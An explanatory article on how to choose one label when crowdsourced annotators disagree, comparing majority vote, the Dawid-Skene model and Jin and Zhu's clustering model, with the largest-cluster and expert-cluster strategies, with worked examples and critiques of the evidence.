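# Choosing a consensus answer when annotators disagree: the largest group or the most expert group

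## What annotators disagree about, and why one answer is chosen

Data annotators answer questions about photographs, sentences, medical records and other items so that a machine-learning system can learn from the answers or researchers can test it against them. Because any one annotator may be wrong, project organisers commonly put the same question to several. The answers often differ, and the organisers must then choose one for the dataset. This choice is hardest when the question is partly about fact and partly about taste.

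One such question is whether a picture is related to fashion. Loni, Larson and colleagues (2013), in *Crowdsourcing for Social Multimedia at MediaEval 2013*, describe a collection of photographs they gathered from the photo-sharing site Flickr by searching for words such as "dress", "trousers" and "tuxedo". For each picture, they paid three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say whether it was related to fashion. The workers could answer yes, no or not sure.

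Suppose the three workers disagree about whether a picture of wedding guests is related to fashion. One of them may have clicked without looking, or the photograph may be so dark that a worker mistook a tuxedo for a waiter's uniform. The question may also be ambiguous, since "related to fashion" could mean that clothes are visible or that they are the main subject of the picture. Even two attentive workers who read the question in the same way may have different standards for what counts as fashion. Loni and colleagues list unserious workers, difficult tasks and natural variation in judgement as causes of noisy answers. They showed workers examples of fashion and non-fashion pictures to make their decisions more consistent in ambiguous cases.

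Better instructions can reduce ambiguity, but the wording of a question can also change the answers. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which annotators judged outfits against the same description, framed in two ways. Annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code forbade. They seem to have thought about who would get into trouble. Annotators have also disagreed on questions that look factual, such as whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird" in image classification.

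### Counting the correct options

*Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (Jin, Zhu, Carman and Buntine, 2018) sorts questions by how many of the available answers are correct. An objective question has one correct option. Asking whether two shop listings describe the same product is close to this type. In a purely subjective question, such as which colour of shirt someone likes, every option is correct. A partly subjective question has more than one correct option and at least one wrong one.

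Taken strictly, that last definition excludes yes-or-no questions, because with only two options a question cannot have "more than one but not all" of them correct. This is awkward, because the authors' leading example, fashion judgement, is a yes-or-no question. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018), from the same research group, avoids the problem by adding a third answer. Annotators may reasonably differ over whether the person in a picture is fashionably dressed, but they should agree that "there is no person in it" is wrong. Jin and Zhu instead treat subjectivity as a matter of degree. They define it as a question's tendency to have two or more correct answers, and measure it as the expected number of correct answers. For a yes-or-no question that number can range from one to two, so whether someone is fashionably dressed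 is nearly a matter of fact for a picture at 1.1 and nearly a matter of taste for one at 1.9.

### Difficulty is a different property

Difficulty here means whatever makes annotators miss the answer they would themselves count as correct, such as poor lighting in a photograph. Annotators may still disagree about a clear, well-lit photograph of an ordinary raincoat if they differ on what counts as a raincoat.

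Jin and Zhu describe a task in which workers said whether pictures contained sky. One picture showed an extraterrestrial sky, which novices tended not to recognise. Their model rated the picture as hard but low in subjectivity, which seems right because the picture does contain sky and anyone who says otherwise is mistaken. In another task, workers said which pictures were beautiful. The model rated a landscape as more subjective than a picture of a single object, and viewers who disagreed about the landscape were not necessarily mistaken.

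Both properties produce disagreement, but only difficulty makes an answer worse. An annotator who misses the alien sky has given a bad answer by her own standards, and she would presumably change it if someone pointed the sky out. An annotator who finds the landscape dull has reported her judgement accurately. The survey also describes preferences as independent of ability, an assumption one might doubt because training in design probably changes what a person finds fashionable as well as how well she sees it.

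Jin and Zhu tested whether people can tell the two properties apart. They asked five students, three of them keen photographers, to rank 60 pictures by how hard they were to judge correctly and then by how subjective they were. The students merged their rankings by discussion and vote, and each merged ranking agreed well with the model's corresponding estimate. The test was small, but the result suggests that the distinction is usable in practice.

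A two-to-one vote on a single question doesn't show whether the dissenter misread the picture or holds a stricter idea of fashion. Over many questions, though, a worker with a different standard should dissent in a pattern, and others who share that standard should dissent on the same questions. Jin and Zhu looked for such patterns by computing how often each pair of workers agreed on the questions they had both answered. The workers fell into three visible blocks in the fashion task, but no groups stood out in the product-matching task. Jin and Zhu conjecture that the blocks reflect different leanings among the correct answers.

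The fashion evidence is weaker than the picture of three blocks suggests. The dataset had 199 workers and 3,837 images, with three answers per image. At most 11,511 of the 19,701 possible pairs of workers could have labeled an image in common. Jin and Zhu gave pairs with no shared images a similarity of practically zero, so the blocks may partly reflect which workers happened to label the same images.

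### Why a dataset usually carries one label per item

When several answers can be correct, some researchers record them all, but Fleisig and colleagues describe the usual practice as collecting several answers per item and merging them into one "ground truth" label. Such a label is a reference answer when it comes with a dataset and researchers treat it as correct in scoring.

Organisers choose one answer for practical reasons. A classifier normally gives one output per item, and the simplest way to score it is to compare it with one reference answer. The MediaEval organisers scored contestants this way, using labels that marked each item as fashion-related or not. Organisers also use repeated answers to check for spam and inattention, which encourages them to see disagreement as a defect that merging removes. Fleisig and colleagues cite Plank's finding that even among papers that set out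 to preserve disagreement, most still evaluate their models against merged labels. AI developers face the same problem when annotators compare two replies and the developers want a single verdict to train on.

The reference answers may also come from a vote. For the main MediaEval test set, the organisers ran a further round of labelling with stricter quality checks and treated the majority answer among three workers as correct. They also dropped pictures that most workers had marked "not sure". If a contestant's method sided with a well-founded minority on a picture, its answer would have counted as an error.

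### Majority vote and the Dawid-Skene model

Majority vote takes the answer that most annotators gave. It needs no information about the annotators and weights them equally. As the survey points out, this amounts to assuming that the answers are independent and of equal quality, which is seldom true when some workers are careful and others are not.

A majority vote can also discard valid answers. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which ten workers describe a sound in keywords. Five write "animal", three "dog barking", two "walking", one "echo" and one "loud". The majority-vote score keeps only "animal" and discards "dog barking", which is compatible with "animal" and more informative.

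Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more refined approach in medicine to estimate how often each observer errs when nobody knows the patient's true condition. Their data were anaesthetists' ratings, on a four-point scale, of 45 patients' health before surgery. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) use the same data as a worked example in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*.

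The Dawid-Skene model gives every item one true category and every annotator a table of error rates. Each row of the table stands for a possible true category, and the entries in the row are the probabilities that the annotator will give each answer when that category is the true one. The diagonal holds her chances of being right. Neither the true categories nor the tables are known at the start, so the method works out each from the other:

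1. Begin with a rough guess at the answers, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing her answers with the current guesses. Estimate also how common each category is.
3. Recalculate how probable each category is for each item. To do this, multiply the category's overall frequency by the probability, under that category, of every answer the annotators gave, and rescale so that the results add up to one.
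4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose that yes and no are equally common overall. Two annotators who are right 70% of the time say yes to a picture, and one who is right 95% of the time says no. The support for yes is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.0245, and the support for no is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.0855. When these are rescaled to sum to 1, no has a probability of about 78%, so the single reliable annotator outweighs the two others. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, call the model "justifiably popular".

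Majority vote and Dawid-Skene nevertheless both assume that each question has one correct answer. This is harmless for a question about an alien sky, but on a partly subjective question it gives annotators with a different standard a high error rate. Suppose four of five annotators count only stylish clothes as fashion, while the fifth counts any clothes at all. The four outvote her on plain raincoats, so the estimated answer for those pictures is no, and her yes counts as an error. Because she applies her standard consistently, these errors become strong evidence in the model that she is unreliable. If she says yes to half of all the pictures whose estimated answer is no, her yes can at most double the odds of yes in the next round, whereas a yes from a colleague who is right 95% of the time multiplies them by 19.

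A similar pattern appears in real ratings that Pullin and colleagues also analyse, five dentists' judgements of X-rayed teeth. All five called 1,880 of the teeth healthy, and on another 789 only the fifth dentist saw decay. In the fitted model, the first four are highly accurate on healthy teeth and weaker on decayed ones, while the fifth is much better on decayed teeth than on healthy ones. A tooth is either decayed or not, so these judgements can be wrong, even if the fifth dentist simply had a lower threshold for calling something decay. The same pattern of answers about raincoats would yield the same kind of error rates, even though there is no comparable fact for those answers to get right or wrong.

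Researchers ran into this tension early. In *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (1980), Wilson, Williams, Skene and colleagues asked ten anaesthetists to judge the fitness of 200 patients for surgery. They identified clusters of anaesthetists who agreed well with one another, and used a separate technique to estimate one "true" category for each patient. Han and colleagues add item difficulty to the model to explain why some items attract more mistakes, but they still aim to infer one consensus category per item.

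Human supervisors, like the models, have trouble telling minority opinions from noise. Fleisig and colleagues cite interviews by Kapania and colleagues in which machine-learning practitioners could not distinguish the two. Even Dumitrache and colleagues, whose method is designed to preserve disagreement, remove workers whose agreement with the others falls outside the normal range for the task. They say they do this to catch spammers, not to punish dissent, and they check samples by hand, but they could still remove a careful annotator who applies a rare standard.

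### Two ways to choose between groups

Jin and Zhu drop the assumption that each question has a single correct answer. Their statistical model infers clusters of annotators from similar patterns of answers across many questions. For each cluster, it estimates the answer that the members regard as correct, called the cluster answer. A question can have several cluster answers, so anyone who needs one label still has to choose among them.

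The paper spends one paragraph on how to choose one answer when annotators disagree. The options it gives are to choose arbitrarily or to follow one of two simple strategies. The majority-cluster strategy takes the answer of the cluster with the most annotators. The expert-cluster strategy takes the answer of the cluster whose members have the highest average expertise score. The model estimates this score for each annotator, and a higher score raises the modelled chance of a correct answer.

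"Majority" is used loosely here, because the largest cluster may hold less than half of the annotators. If the 199 fashion workers fell into clusters of 80, 65 and 54, the majority-cluster strategy would use the answer of the 80, although 119 workers belonged to other clusters. If the 54 had the highest average expertise score, the expert-cluster strategy would use theirs. Cluster sizes are counted over the whole dataset, so perhaps none of the three people who judged a particular picture belongs to the cluster whose answer becomes its label.

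## How a model finds groups of annotators and each group's answer

The model can label a picture with a cluster's answer even if none of the cluster's members judged that picture, because it estimates people and questions separately. It uses an annotator's answers across the whole dataset to estimate which standards she tends to apply, and everyone's answers to one question to estimate how people applying each standard would tend to answer it. It then combines these estimates to get any cluster's answer to any question.

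Jin and Zhu call this the Subjectivity-and-Difficulty Response model, and they built it from two older kinds of model. The first, used for quality control in crowdsourcing, uses an annotator's expertise and a question's difficulty to predict whether she will answer correctly, but it allows only one correct answer per question. The second comes from recommender systems, where people with similar tastes tend to like the same films and no rating is wrong. In the combined model, an annotator's taste determines which answer she perceives as correct, and her expertise and the question's difficulty determine how likely she is to give it.

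### From preferences to a response

The model describes how each response could have come about:

1. Each annotator has a set of preference probabilities that add up to one. A preference is a tendency to favour certain answers on certain questions. In the fashion task, one preference might favour yes for any visible clothes and another only for stylish ones. An annotator with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would apply the first standard nine times in ten.
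2. For each question she answers, the model draws one preference at random according to these probabilities.
3. That preference gives every answer option a probability on this question. The model draws the answer she perceives as correct from these probabilities.
4. Her response matches the perceived answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(e − d))), where e is her expertise and d is the question's difficulty. Otherwise she gives one of the other options, each with equal probability.

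The model computes the probabilities in step 3 with a formula called a softmax. Each preference has a weight for each option, and each question has a number for each option, called a latent feature. For each option, the model multiplies the weight by the feature, takes the exponential, and divides it by the sum of the exponentials for all options. For example, if the first preference has weights of 1.39 for yes and 0 for no, the second has weights of 0 for yes and 0.85 for no, and a picture has a feature value of 1 for both options, then yes has a probability of 0.80 under the first preference and 0.30 under the second. If the picture's features were 0.5 for yes and 2 for no, these probabilities would fall to 0.67 and 0.15.

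These numbers come from fitting the model to the responses and have no names. A person would have to add the interpretation "any visible clothes" after looking at the pictures on which the preferences differ.

In step 4, an annotator whose expertise equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of giving the answer she perceives as correct. The chance is 88% if her expertise is two points higher than the difficulty and 12% if it is two points lower. On a yes-or-no question, a chance below 50% means she will probably give the answer she perceives as wrong. Jin and Zhu allow this because some questions are deceptive. In the earlier model they started from, a difficult question could reduce a competent annotator to guessing but never mislead her.

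Suppose an annotator has a 75% chance of perceiving yes as correct. On a question where she has an 88% chance of giving the answer she perceives as correct, she says yes about 69% of the time. On a deceptive question where that chance is 12%, she says yes about 31% of the time, although her taste is the same.

Researchers see only the responses, so the fitting procedure alternates between estimating which preference lay behind each response and adjusting the weights, features, expertise scores and difficulties to fit those estimates. The Dawid-Skene method alternates in a similar way.

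### Telling taste from error

A model cannot distinguish differences in taste from errors using the answers to only one picture. If six of ten annotators answer yes, perhaps 60% of people perceive yes and everyone reports faithfully. Or perhaps all ten perceive yes, but the picture is so dark that each has only a 60% chance of saying so.

In the first design of Jin and Zhu's model, every annotator could have her own preferences, so either taste alone or error alone could explain the variation in responses. They then made the preferences sparse by having annotators share a small set of them and assuming at the start that each person relies mainly on a few. The idea comes from latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds topics in documents by treating each document as a mixture of a few topics from a shared list.

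When the model has only a few preferences to work with, they can only explain disagreements that recur. For example, one shared preference can explain why the same four annotators say no to the wedding guests, the raincoats and the school uniforms. But if a different four dissent each time, two preferences cannot explain every split, and the model has to attribute much of the disagreement to difficulty or low expertise.

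The model also tends to attribute more disagreement to taste when researchers start by assuming that annotators are competent. Jin and Zhu warn that if the starting assumptions put expertise above difficulty for most responses, the model treats most responses as correct. It then infers more correct answers per question and needs more preferences to fit them. Jin and Zhu choose these assumptions and the number of preferences by checking which settings best predict responses they held out.

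A more basic limit is that errors can recur too. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes two annotators who each judge the same claims twice. Both times, the one with medical knowledge says that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, and the other says that this is false. If many annotators shared this misconception, they would dissent together on medical questions just as lenient fashion judges dissent together on raincoats.

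Asking the same question twice helps detect careless errors. In another of Chew and colleagues' examples, an annotator first says that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is and later denies it, which suggests distraction. But repeating a question can't distinguish a stable misconception from a stable preference, because both produce consistent answers. Clustering can show that some people answer alike, but someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether they share a preference or a misconception.

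### Clusters and their answers

Once the model has estimated each annotator's preference probabilities, Jin and Zhu group the annotators with K-means. K-means places a chosen number of centres, assigns each annotator to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. They choose the number of clusters with the elbow method, adding clusters until another one no longer brings members much closer to their centres.

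The number of clusters can differ from the number of preferences. With two preferences, one probability is enough to describe each annotator, because the two probabilities sum to 1. K-means then divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each cluster. Jin and Zhu found three clusters among workers who looked for sky in pictures and four among workers who judged beauty, with two preferences in both cases. A cluster in the middle of the range may contain people who mix two standards, or people who gave too few responses for the model to place them. If annotators are spread along the range without clear gaps, the boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary, yet they can determine which cluster is largest.

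Jin and Zhu use clusters because typically only three or five people answer each question, which is too few to reveal the range of answers that people might regard as correct. For each cluster, the model takes the members' average preference probabilities as weights:

P(yes for the cluster) = sum over preferences of (weight of the preference in the cluster × probability of yes under that preference)

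A cluster's answer is the option with the highest probability. In the earlier picture example, yes has a probability of 0.8 under the first preference and 0.3 under the second. Members of cluster A have average weights of 0.9 on the first preference and 0.1 on the second, while members of cluster B have weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

- Cluster A: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, so its answer is yes.
- Cluster B: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, so its answer is no.

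This formula leaves out expertise and difficulty because it estimates what the members consider correct, before any mistakes in answering. If all three people who judged the picture belong to cluster A, the figure of 0.40 for cluster B is extrapolated from how B's members differed from A's on other pictures, assuming they would differ in the same way here.

The cluster answer also doesn't show how close the two options were. Cluster B's answer is no, but only by odds of 60 to 40. Two clusters whose probabilities of yes are 0.51 and 0.49 would count as disagreeing, although they are practically identical.

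Jin and Zhu keep the probabilities when they measure how subjective a question is. They draw one perceived answer for each cluster, count the distinct answers, and average the count over 50,000 repetitions. With two clusters, the average can be calculated directly. Clusters A and B both draw yes with probability 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 and both draw no with probability 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. They agree 45% of the time and differ 55% of the time, so the expected number of distinct correct answers is 1 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.55 = 1.55.

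This measure counts uncertainty within a cluster as well as disagreement between clusters. Two clusters that both favour yes with a probability of 0.6 draw different answers 48% of the time and score 1.48, even though both clusters' answer is yes. Adding a third identical cluster raises the score to 1.72. The scores can still rank questions within one task, which is how Jin and Zhu use them, but comparing scores between tasks with different numbers of clusters would be risky.

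### Testing for groups with held-out answers

K-means will divide any set of annotators, whether or not they have different standards. Jin and Zhu therefore tested whether allowing for more than one preference improves the model's predictions. They hid one response from each annotator, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden responses, repeating this over 100 random selections. A second preference should improve the predictions on a partly subjective task, but on an objective task it should only fit noise and make them worse.

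The table gives the average scores as percentages. For yes-or-no predictions, the score is the share that were right. The last column gives the number of questions that an average pair of workers both answered, calculated from the dataset sizes assuming that answers are spread evenly over the questions.

| Task | One preference | Two preferences | Change in points | Questions shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
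| *Objective* | | | | |
| Order of events | 89.67 | 89.15 | −0.52 | 7 |
| Dog breeds | 69.70 | 66.25 | −3.45 | 6 |
| Duck identification | 84.27 | 83.88 | −0.39 | 136 |
| Matching products | 83.96 | 82.91 | −1.05 | 1.6 |
| *Partly subjective* | | | | |
| Beauty 1 | 67.36 | 69.44 | +2.08 | 12 |
| Beauty 2 | 69.14 | 69.98 | +0.84 | 12 |
| Sky | 88.89 | 89.62 | +0.73 | 12 |
| Building | 89.97 | 90.26 | +0.29 | 12 |
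| Computer | 80.98 | 81.17 | +0.19 | 12 |
| Document relevance 1 | 39.56 | 39.85 | +0.29 | 0.2 |
| Document relevance 2 | 44.26 | 44.81 | +0.55 | 0.5 |
| Fashion | 75.17 | 75.89 | +0.72 | 0.6 |
| Facial expression | 71.81 | 72.03 | +0.22 | 60 |
| Adult content | 74.69 | 74.94 | +0.25 | 0.4 |

The change has the expected sign in all 14 tasks. If the tests were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 16,000 times. They are not fully independent, because the same 402 workers did the five picture tasks from Beauty 1 to Computer, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss as chance. Three preferences did as well as two on the second relevance task and worse on the other nine. On four of those nine, three preferences also did worse than one.

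The gains are small, with nine of the ten under one percentage point. In the fashion task, each round hid 199 responses, so a gain of 0.72 points means one or two more correct predictions per round. Jin and Zhu give no error bars for these averages. They also chose the model's settings using the same kind of held-out accuracy that the table reports, which probably inflates the figures a little. Tuning can't fully explain the gains, though, because the same tuning did not make the second preference help on the objective tasks.

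These margins support the claim that some workers share a way of answering that a single common standard does not capture. They are too small to show that the clusters are well separated or that the model has put any particular worker in the right cluster.

The list of partly subjective tasks also includes some that, oddly, look like questions of fact, such as whether a picture contains a building or a computer. The second preference helped on those too. Workers may have different standards for how much of a building has to be visible, or some may share a habit of overlooking things in the background. The test would give the same result in either case.

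A further comparison weakens the argument that good predictions show a question has several correct answers. Jin and Zhu compared their model with four others that assume one correct answer per question, again by predicting held-out responses on the ten partly subjective tasks. Their model predicted best on seven of the tasks. It was significantly better than three of the other models, but not significantly better than the fourth, the Multi-dimensional Wisdom of Crowds, which describes each worker and each question with several numbers and allows for personal bias. On the fashion task, that model predicted 76.3% of the held-out responses, and Jin and Zhu's predicted 76.6%. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore explain much of what looks like a second correct answer as personal bias.

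### Grouping annotators by errors or by background

*Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2014) also groups annotators, but keeps one correct answer per item. Its groups, called communities, consist of annotators who make similar errors. Each annotator has a table of error rates, as in the Dawid-Skene model. The model adds the assumption that her table is a slightly altered copy of her community's. This helps when most annotators have labelled only a few items, because the model can use the community's error rates to estimate hers. On one dataset, when labels were scarce, the method was up to 8.4 percentage points more accurate against reference answers than the next best one.

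In that dataset, 1,118 workers saw two pages of search results for the same query and said which they preferred, or that they had no preference. The model found four communities of workers: an accurate one (4% of workers), a mostly accurate one (15%), one that mostly picked a side (47%), and one that almost always reported no preference (34%). Venanzi and colleagues call the last two biased. That is fair if one page really is better and a competent judge would notice, but these workers may just have a different threshold for reporting a difference.

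The model uses communities of this kind to weigh the evidence for a single label, and the communities have no answers of their own. The choice between the largest group's answer and the most expert group's is in effect built into the model, so the organiser never gets to make it. An organiser who sees only the final labels would not know that there was a choice.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) allows each item one correct label per group, using groups that the organisers already know, such as age groups or genders. In its model, each annotator gives her own group's label with some probability and otherwise answers from habit, regardless of the item. The model therefore does not rate an annotator as unreliable for disagreeing with the majority when she agrees with her own group.

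A test of the model used simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group. The model's estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumes one correct label per item. The simulated annotators behaved just as the model assumes, so the result shows what the method can do when the groups are real and the organisers know who belongs to them.

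With real annotators, the results were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used the model to clean labels for politeness and offensiveness, then trained classifiers on the cleaned labels to predict how each group would answer. For politeness, this worked better than the alternatives when they divided annotators by age, gender or education, but not by race. For offensiveness, it made no significant difference. Many of the hard cases depended on questions such as whether swearing in a friendly compliment is offensive, and people's views on those questions did not divide by demographic group.

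Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, object to grouping annotators by background because people who share a background do not necessarily judge alike. They train a model to predict each annotator's response to each text, cluster the model's internal representations of those responses, and only then check which backgrounds appear in each cluster. This avoids deciding in advance which differences between people matter, but the clusters are often poorly separated. In a dataset about media bias, the best number of clusters ranged from 5 to 19, depending on the model and on how they compressed the data. They measured separation with a silhouette score, which compares how close points are to their own cluster with how close they are to the nearest other cluster. Only two of the 18 combinations they report for K-means on this dataset passed 0.5, their threshold for moderate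 separation.

The number of clusters matters to organisers who take the largest cluster's answer. If one reasonable analysis gives 5 clusters and another gives 19, the largest cluster may not be the same in both.

### When annotators share few questions

Grouping people by their answers requires evidence of how they answer the same questions. In both relevance tasks, the fashion task and the adult-content task, an average pair of workers shared less than one question. Suppose two annotators never make mistakes but have standards that differ on one question in five. If they share a single question, they will agree 80% of the time. Even if they share ten, they have an 11% chance of agreeing on all of them. Real annotators also make mistakes, so two people with the same standard will sometimes disagree.

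Jin and Zhu's model can link two workers who share no questions but both overlap with a third, using the features of the questions they answered. With only three answers per question, however, it has little data for estimating those features. Its estimate for a worker who gave only a few answers will stay close to its starting assumptions about her. K-means will still assign her to a cluster, and she will count towards its size as much as someone with hundreds of answers. Such workers are common, because contributions to crowdsourced datasets are often very uneven. In GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled for emotion, annotators labelled anywhere from 3 to 4,800 items, as Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Majority Voting*.

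The model is least accurate for small groups. Ivey and colleagues repeated their simulation with minority groups of different sizes, on questions with two options. When the minority made up 30% of the annotators and five people labelled each item, the model recovered the minority's opinion 92% of the time. With a minority of 10% and three people per item, it did so only 62% of the time. In the second case, about 73% of the items would have no label from any minority annotator, so the model has to estimate the group's opinion on them from other items.

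That 62% is lower than the accuracy of assuming that the minority always agreed with the majority. The two groups disagreed on only a fifth of the items in this simulation, so that assumption would have been right about 80% of the time. For the 10% minority, the model did not pass 80% until nine people labelled each item. With fewer labels per item, an organiser would have estimated the minority's answers more accurately by using the majority's answers than by using the model.

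The questions that people share may also be unusual. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who named a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. Her measured agreement with each of the other two annotators rose about fivefold when the comparison covered only those items, perhaps because she labelled the ones where the emotion was obvious. The higher figure doesn't measure her agreement on the rest, so a method that compares annotators only where both gave a label could group her with people whose standards she doesn't share.

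*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examined models that predict individual annotators' labels and found no significant evidence that they do better on people who gave more labels. How far a person agreed with the other annotators mattered much more. This suggests that sparse data may matter less than one would expect, but it does little to help recover a minority's standard. A model can predict a person who usually agrees with everyone else from almost no information about her, and the people it predicts badly are the dissenters whom clustering is supposed to find.

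## Taking the answer of the largest group

The largest cluster of annotators usually supplies the most data, so the model tends to estimate its answers best. This is a practical reason to use them as the labels. Jin and Zhu label every question with the answer of the cluster that is largest over the whole dataset. They don't hold a separate vote on each question, so their results can differ from majority vote.

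### How the rule departs from majority vote

Suppose that 40% of annotators count only stylish clothes as fashion, 35% count any clothes that are the main subject of the picture, and 25% count any visible clothes. For a photograph of a plain raincoat on a hanger, the first cluster answers "no" and the other two answer "yes". The majority-cluster strategy labels the picture "no", although "yes" would win by 60 to 40 if all the annotators voted.

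Any two of these clusters outnumber the third. In a yes-or-no vote weighted by cluster size, whichever side had two clusters would win, so all three would have equal power. Under the majority-cluster strategy, the 40% cluster settles every question, however the other 60% answer.

The number of clusters can also change the label. The clusters of 35% and 25% disagree only about pictures where clothes are visible but aren't the main subject. If K-means had been set to produce two clusters instead of three, it might have merged them into a cluster of 60%, and the raincoat would have counted as fashion. Elections have a similar problem when two like-minded candidates split their supporters' votes. The elbow method doesn't prevent such a split between clusters because it doesn't take their answers into account.

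The majority-cluster strategy can also differ from majority vote because only a few people judge each picture. If two members of the 25% cluster say yes to a picture and one member of the largest cluster says no, majority vote gives yes. The majority-cluster strategy gives no, if the lone member answered as her cluster would. The two yes answers still influence the model's estimates, but they do not count as votes. If organisers draw three annotators at random for each picture, a cluster with 40% of the annotators will be outnumbered on about 65% of the pictures, including about 22% that none of its members judge.

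The strategy does make labels more consistent. Under majority vote, the label depends on which three people happened to see the picture. In the raincoat example, the vote would be yes about 65% of the time, so two almost identical raincoats would get different labels about 46% of the time. Using one cluster throughout applies the same standard to both. But any cluster would give this consistency, so it is no reason to prefer the largest.

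### How well the strategy matched the reference answers

Jin and Zhu chose this strategy for their experiments because most of their datasets came from relatively simple tasks, whose reference answers they believed were more likely to be mainstream opinions. This prediction about the reference answers doesn't establish whether people with mainstream opinions judge fashion better than others.

They tested the strategy on five partly subjective tasks. They left out the picture tasks with only 60 questions in total because the scores were too close to be informative. The table gives the percentage of reference answers that each method matched. The best rival is the highest-scoring of five methods that assume one correct answer per question. These include GLAD, the older model of expertise and difficulty that Jin and Zhu built on.

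| Task | Largest cluster | Majority vote | Best rival | Questions gained over best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document relevance 1 | 49.98 | 45.22 | 46.97 (Venanzi and colleagues' communities) | 54 of 1,787 |
| Document relevance 2 | 47.52 | 45.44 | 46.04 (Venanzi and colleagues' communities) | 9 of 585 |
| Fashion | 87.33 | 85.80 | 87.00 (Multi-dimensional Wisdom of Crowds) | 13 of 3,837 |
| Facial expression | 64.23 | 64.04 | 64.04 (majority vote) | 1 of 584 |
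| Adult content | 75.98 | 75.68 | 75.87 (GLAD) | under 1 of 333 |

The largest cluster's answers scored highest on all five tasks, but only the first result is much evidence of a real advantage. Jin and Zhu give no significance tests for these scores, but the questions that exactly one of the two methods got right allow a rough check. The gain of 54 on the first task would be statistically significant unless there were more than about 750 such questions. The limit is about 20 for the second relevance task and about 40 for fashion, so those gains could easily be due to chance. On the last two tasks, which had nine or ten answers per question, simply counting votes worked practically as well.

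The scores also do not isolate the effect of choosing the largest cluster, because Jin and Zhu's model differs from its rivals in other ways. For example, it allows for deceptive questions, which GLAD does not. On the objective task of identifying ducks, their model had a single preference, so there were no clusters to choose between. It still matched 69% of the reference answers, compared with 62% for GLAD.

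A fair test of the strategy would keep the fitted model and change only the cluster whose answer becomes the label. In the preprint of their paper, Jin and Zhu report no such comparison and no results for the expert-cluster strategy. They also don't report how often the clusters' answers differed, or how often the largest cluster was also the most expert, in which case the two strategies would produce identical labels. Jin and colleagues describe the model again in their survey but don't mention a comparison.

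### What a mainstream answer key can show

Suppose that 60% of the workers on a platform have a strict standard of fashion, 40% have a lenient one, and the two groups disagree about 1,000 pictures. The organisers create reference answers by asking three more workers about each picture and taking the majority answer, as the MediaEval organisers did for their main test set. The strict answer becomes the reference for about 648 pictures, so the strict group scores about 65% and the lenient group about 35%. If 60% of the workers had been lenient, the scores would have been reversed, even though the pictures and the two standards were the same.

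Such a test measures how well a method recovers the mainstream answer from a few noisy labels, which is useful to an organiser who wants that answer. It cannot show that the mainstream answer is right, because the answer key comes from the mainstream. To check that, someone would have to establish the answer in another way, for instance by finding out where a photograph of a strange sky was taken. On a partly subjective question, even that would only rule out the wrong options, and several clusters' answers might remain.

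The strategy's clearest gain came on the relevance task, but the reason for using it there looks weak because the results fit Jin and Zhu's explanation poorly. If the reference answers were mainstream opinions, the largest cluster should have matched far more than half of them. Either the people who wrote the reference answers often disagreed with the mainstream opinion among these workers, or the model often misjudged that opinion.

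### Treating group size as evidence of reliability

A better argument for large groups is that careful people tend to agree with one another, while careless people give scattered answers. In *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, Tian and Zhu (2012) built a model on this idea to measure workers' reliability on questions with several reasonable answers, without assuming a single correct one.

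They had 402 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk complete nine tasks each. In three tasks, workers picked out which of 12 pictures contained sky, a building or a computer. In two, they chose the six most beautiful of 12 pictures, and in the other four, they counted the people, animals or apples in a picture. Jin and Zhu later reused the data from the first five tasks.

Tian and Zhu's method groups workers separately for each task:

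1. For every pair of workers, it estimates the probability that they belong to the same group from how far apart their answers are.
2. It adds up these probabilities for each worker, counting the worker herself as 1, to get the expected size of her group.
3. It finds one reliability number per worker and one clarity number per task so that their products come as close as possible to the expected group sizes:

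group size ≈ worker's reliability × task's clarity

Task clarity ranged from 10.2, for counting 27 apples partly hidden by branches, to 69.4, for counting five people. A worker with a reliability of 5 should therefore belong to a group of about 51 when counting the apples and about 347 when counting the people.

Tian and Zhu tested whether reliability carries over between tasks by estimating it from the five picture-choosing tasks alone and then looking at the counting tasks. In most comparisons, the workers with the highest reliability gave much more consistent counts than those with the lowest. This suggests that the reliability estimate reflects something stable about people, such as how much care they take, although people can also agree on a wrong count.

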